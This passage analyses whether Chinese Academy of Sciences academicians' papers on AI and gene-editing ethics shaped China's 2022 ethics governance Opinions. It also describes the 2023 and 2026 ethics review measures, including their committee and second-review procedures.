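Both papers belong to a set of articles on ethics governance in the academy's bulletin. The editors planned the set around the Academic Divisions' advisory projects and hoped it would support national decision-making. They opened their introduction with the Party Central Committee's 2019 call for a better system of ethics governance. The leadership had therefore chosen the subject before the academicians published their ideas.

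Tan Tieniu, who had lectured the legislature on AI in 2018, wrote the first paper, *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (2021), with a colleague from the CAS Institute of Automation and a law scholar from Renmin University. They described ten kinds of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to mass unemployment and AI weapons. One of their examples was the fatal 2018 accident in Arizona involving an Uber self-driving car, which they blamed on a design decision rather than the sensors. To make rides more comfortable, Uber had made the system ignore obstacles that it classified as leaves or plastic bags.

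Tan and his co-authors regarded AI as a tool because, in their view, a machine without free will cannot bear responsibility. They therefore wanted regulators to consider the people, laws and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. Their paper contains proposals on education, ethical norms, technology, law and international cooperation. They recommended ethics training for scientists, ethics committees in AI institutes and companies, and detailed guidelines for the most important uses of AI. They also recommended clearer patent rules for algorithms and lifelong education for workers whose jobs AI might take. They wanted a national ethics committee to assess the risks of new applications regularly.

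The plant physiologist Xu Zhihong wrote the gene-editing paper with information analysts from CAS and two staff members of the Academic Divisions' office. Xu and colleagues wanted funders to weigh ethical and safety risks before paying for a project. They proposed national guiding principles for medical research on gene editing, including agreed methods for testing the safety of treatments. They also recommended that research institutes supervise their own work through independent committees, and that ethicists, lawyers and scientists start studying each new technology as soon as it emerges.

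It is hard to say whether these proposals came before the public draft of July 2021. Judging by the project numbers, the gene-editing study began in 2017, before He Jiankui's announcement, and the AI study in 2018. Each article's identification number in the bulletin also includes a date, probably when the editors registered the manuscript. The date is 16 March 2021 for Xu's paper and 4 June for Tan's, so the first versions were probably older than the draft. But both groups revised their papers until 1 November, and Tan's group cited a document from late September, so they could have added or changed any of the proposals after reading the draft. Either group may also have sent the leadership an earlier report that remains unpublished.

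The 2026 collection of academicians' advice includes a third piece, an advisory report on strengthening education in research integrity and ethics and building a governance system. The collection's opening reports date from 2021, and the text printed after this one forecasts temperatures for the winter of 2020–21, so the ethics report is probably about as old. It may be the piece most likely to have influenced the Opinions, since advisory reports go to the leadership and journal articles don't necessarily. Its title also links education with governance, as the Opinions do. But a report from 2021 could have come before or after the July draft, and the shared theme doesn't show that the report and the Opinions made the same recommendations.

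### What is in the Opinions

Xinhua published the full text of the Opinions on 20 March 2022. The Opinions set out five principles: research and technology should promote human well-being, respect the right to life, treat people fairly, keep risks under reasonable control and be open and transparent. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies have the main responsibility for putting these principles into practice. Any of these institutions working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on sensitive questions. Experiments on people or laboratory animals need a committee's approval, and an institution that cannot form a committee must use another institution's.

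The leadership planned further checks for the riskiest research. The National Ethics Committee was to draw up a list of high-risk activities, which institutions would have to register. Outside experts would recheck the decisions of the institutions' own committees. International projects would need approval in every participating country. Anyone who broke the rules could lose grants, awards and professional qualifications, and Party members could also face Party discipline.

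Ethics was to become an important part of university courses and of the training scientists receive when they start a job or project. The leadership also promised to study possible laws for the life sciences, medicine and AI by 2025. It wanted journalists to report ethical problems accurately without turning everything into an ethical problem.

### Comparing the proposals with the Opinions

| Academicians' proposal | 2022 Opinions | Others with a similar idea |
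|---|---|---|
| Ethics committees in research institutes (both papers) and AI companies (Tan's) | Compulsory for sensitive work in the life sciences, medicine and AI | The science and finance ministries, January 2019 |
| Ethics training for scientists (both papers) | Part of starting a job or taking on a project | The AI governance committee, which called for better ethical literacy in September 2021 |
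| Checks on ethical risk before funding (Xu's paper) | Supervision of publicly funded programmes from the call for proposals to the final assessment | The National Natural Science Foundation, December 2018 |
| Detailed guidelines for AI (Tan's paper) and gene editing (Xu's) | Guidelines for the life sciences, medicine and AI | Delegates at the national political meetings of March 2021, on gene editing |

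All four matches are real, but none of the proposals is unusual enough to show where the drafters got the idea. Xu's group counted more than 500 Chinese-language articles on the ethics of gene editing by October 2021, many of them from departments of philosophy, law and medicine. A panel discussion on the ethics of new technologies, printed early that year as *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* (2021), included a CAS academician, a CAE academician, Xue Lan of the AI governance committee and Microsoft's chief scientist.

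Matching phrases are no better as evidence. The first principle in the Opinions, promoting human well-being, has the same wording as the first requirement in the AI governance committee's ethics norms of September 2021. "Agile governance", which is also in the Opinions, was already one of the 2019 principles. Judged by matching phrases, the committee, which has no known CAS academician among its members, would have a better claim to have influenced the Opinions than Tan or Xu. And since the norms came out two months after the public draft of the Opinions, the committee may have copied the first phrase from the draft.

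The Opinions include none of the academicians' less common proposals, such as patents for algorithms or lifelong education for displaced workers, which would have been better evidence of their influence. Neither group proposed the most specific part of the Opinions, a list of high-risk activities with a second review by outside experts. The most similar proposal from either group was Tan's, for regular risk assessments by a national committee. The government already had a closer model in the science ministry's 2020 rules, which, as Xu's group noted, placed gene editing with major risks in a high-risk class.

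The two papers therefore reach the third grade of evidence, matching text, only weakly, and even their timing is in doubt.

### Who claimed credit?

Little is public about how officials wrote the Opinions. The Party's Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform approved the document at its 23rd meeting in December 2021, after the consultation in July. Wang Xiaoli, a biosecurity scholar at a CAS institute, mentions the approval in *试论我国生物科技伦理治理现代化的问题和策略*. The general offices issued the final version three months after the approval. No official is known to have credited academicians at any of these stages.

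In a 2025 interview, Hu Haiyan, head of the Academic Divisions' ethics committee, called the Opinions a milestone but did not claim any credit for them. He named three tasks for carrying them out: better governance, more ethics education and more research on new problems. He thought universities should consider ethics review when they assess and promote staff. Medical schools teach ethics to all their students, but courses in science, engineering and agriculture often leave it out, and too few teachers can run an ethics course or work ethics into a technical one. He was also very worried that graduate students would use the Chinese AI model DeepSeek to write their theses.

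Hu did not claim that he or his committee had helped with the Opinions. When the interviewer asked what academicians had done for the country, he said they had played key roles in the nuclear weapons and satellite programme, the 863 programme and the later 973 programme for basic research. The head of the advisory committee gave a similar list in the preface to the 2026 collection, adding newer subjects, including carbon neutrality and rare earths, but not ethics governance. Both lists might leave out confidential advice, but these were occasions for celebrating academicians' achievements, and a known contribution to a milestone would have fitted well.

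### The Opinions reach CAS

There is much clearer evidence that the Opinions influenced the academy. On 12 October 2022 the Party leadership group of CAS issued rules for carrying them out across the academy. Institutes doing sensitive work must form ethics committees and register them with the academy's ethics committee, and those that fail to register may not take on sensitive projects. Registration lasts three years. The Party group added agriculture and the environment to the fields the leadership had named, and told its internal inspectors to make ethics one of their priorities.

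The rules also require academicians to set an example and take a leading role in ethics governance. Each year CAS must hold an ethics symposium where academicians, other scientists and ethicists can develop policy advice, and CAS should speak out quickly when a major ethical incident occurs. The Academic Divisions already held such a symposium, so the Party group was making an existing practice mandatory. The Academic Divisions' ethics committee receives complaints that academicians have broken ethical rules.

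Advice that came out of the symposium after October 2022 therefore resulted partly from the Opinions, but it could still influence later measures.

### How the 2023 review measures work

The Opinions left most of the procedure for later. The science ministry released a draft of the review measures in April 2023 and the final version on 8 October, according to the law firm Han Kun's *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023). The measures took effect on 1 December. They apply to research on people, including their tissue samples and personal data, and on laboratory animals. Other research also needs review if it could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

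The rule on who must have a committee is the one in the Opinions. Under the 2023 review measures, a committee needs at least seven members, among them scientists from the field, experts in ethics or law, both men and women, and people from outside the institution. A review then normally goes through these steps:

1. The researchers assess the ethical risks. If their project falls under the measures, they apply to the committee with a research plan, an emergency plan and details of where their samples or data come from.
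2. At least five committee members meet to discuss the application. For work with algorithms, they check that the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and that the data are secure.
3. The committee decides, usually within 30 days and by a two-thirds majority of those present. It can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. Researchers may appeal to the same committee.
4. The committee checks on approved projects at least once a year in most cases, and can suspend or stop them.

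Two members can handle a low-risk project by a shorter procedure. In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish within 72 hours.

Seven kinds of research need a second review. Three concern AI and related systems: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations where safety or health is at risk. The other four include clinical research on brain implants and basic research that alters the genes of human embryos.

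For the second review, a ministry or provincial authority appoints at least five experts, none of whom may sit on the committee that approved the project. They examine whether the first decision was lawful and reasonable, and need a two-thirds majority to endorse it. The institution's committee then makes the final decision and, if the project goes ahead, normally checks on it every six months. A second review isn't needed where regulators already approve such projects and make ethics a condition of approval.

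In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024), Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin praised the list and the second review as innovations. Both were already in the Opinions, though. The science ministry and its partners turned them into a working procedure and changed who was in charge of the list. The National Ethics Committee was originally supposed to draw it up. The ministry now publishes it, and the committee gives the ministry expert advice on important matters.

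### Why issuing the measures is not advice

The science ministry, CAS and CAE issued the measures with seven other bodies: the ministries of education, industry and agriculture, the health commission, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the national association for science and technology, and the military's science and technology commission. Many of the seven supervise institutions that have to follow the measures. CAS has to apply the measures in its institutes across the country, so its agreement was useful whether or not any academician had ideas about ethics review. CAE may have taken part because of its ministry-level rank.

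The Academic Divisions were not among the issuing bodies. The leaders of CAS are often academicians, but when they approve a regulation they act as heads of a state institution. CAS's role as a joint issuer is therefore not evidence even of participation by academicians, the lowest grade. Academicians may have commented on the draft, and some of Tan's proposals would have been relevant, including his call to study where AI needs risk assessments and algorithm audits. There is no known record that the drafters used his proposals.

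### The AI ethics measures of 2026

In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft ethics review rules specifically for AI. CSET's translation of the draft lists eleven drafting bodies, including CAS but not CAE, although CAE's members had contributed far more to the 2017 plan. CAS may have been included more because it runs AI laboratories that would have to follow the rules than because of its academicians' expertise.

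The final version is the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial). The Chinese text is dated 20 March 2026, and the industry ministry announced it on 3 April, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports. Ten bodies issued the measures, one fewer than had drafted them. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an English translation, mentions the ministry and "nine other government agencies" without naming them. CAS helped draft the measures as an institution, but it is not clear whether it was still involved when they were issued.

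The ministry and its partners replaced "management services" in the draft's title with "review" and made human well-being and privacy separate subjects for reviewers to examine. Local authorities and ministries can set up service centres to review projects for other organisations, and the final version bars a centre from carrying out both the first and the second review of the same project. The final version is weaker in one respect, because applicants no longer have to assess explicitly how others might misuse or abuse their technology, only the risks of its expected uses.

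The new rule probably requires an ethics committee only for sensitive research, because it refers back to the 2023 review measures, which set that limit. Geopolitechs reads it more broadly, concluding that every organisation developing AI must now have a committee. The second review covers the same three kinds of AI as before. Developers may skip it if they already have to register or get approval under the rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and if the authorities check ethics as part of that process. This exemption could cover many of the best-known AI products.

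The industry ministry has since begun to test the system through a pilot programme in provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), which lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the growing risks. In late August the ministry said it was organising reviews and services in several cities, Beijing News reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026).
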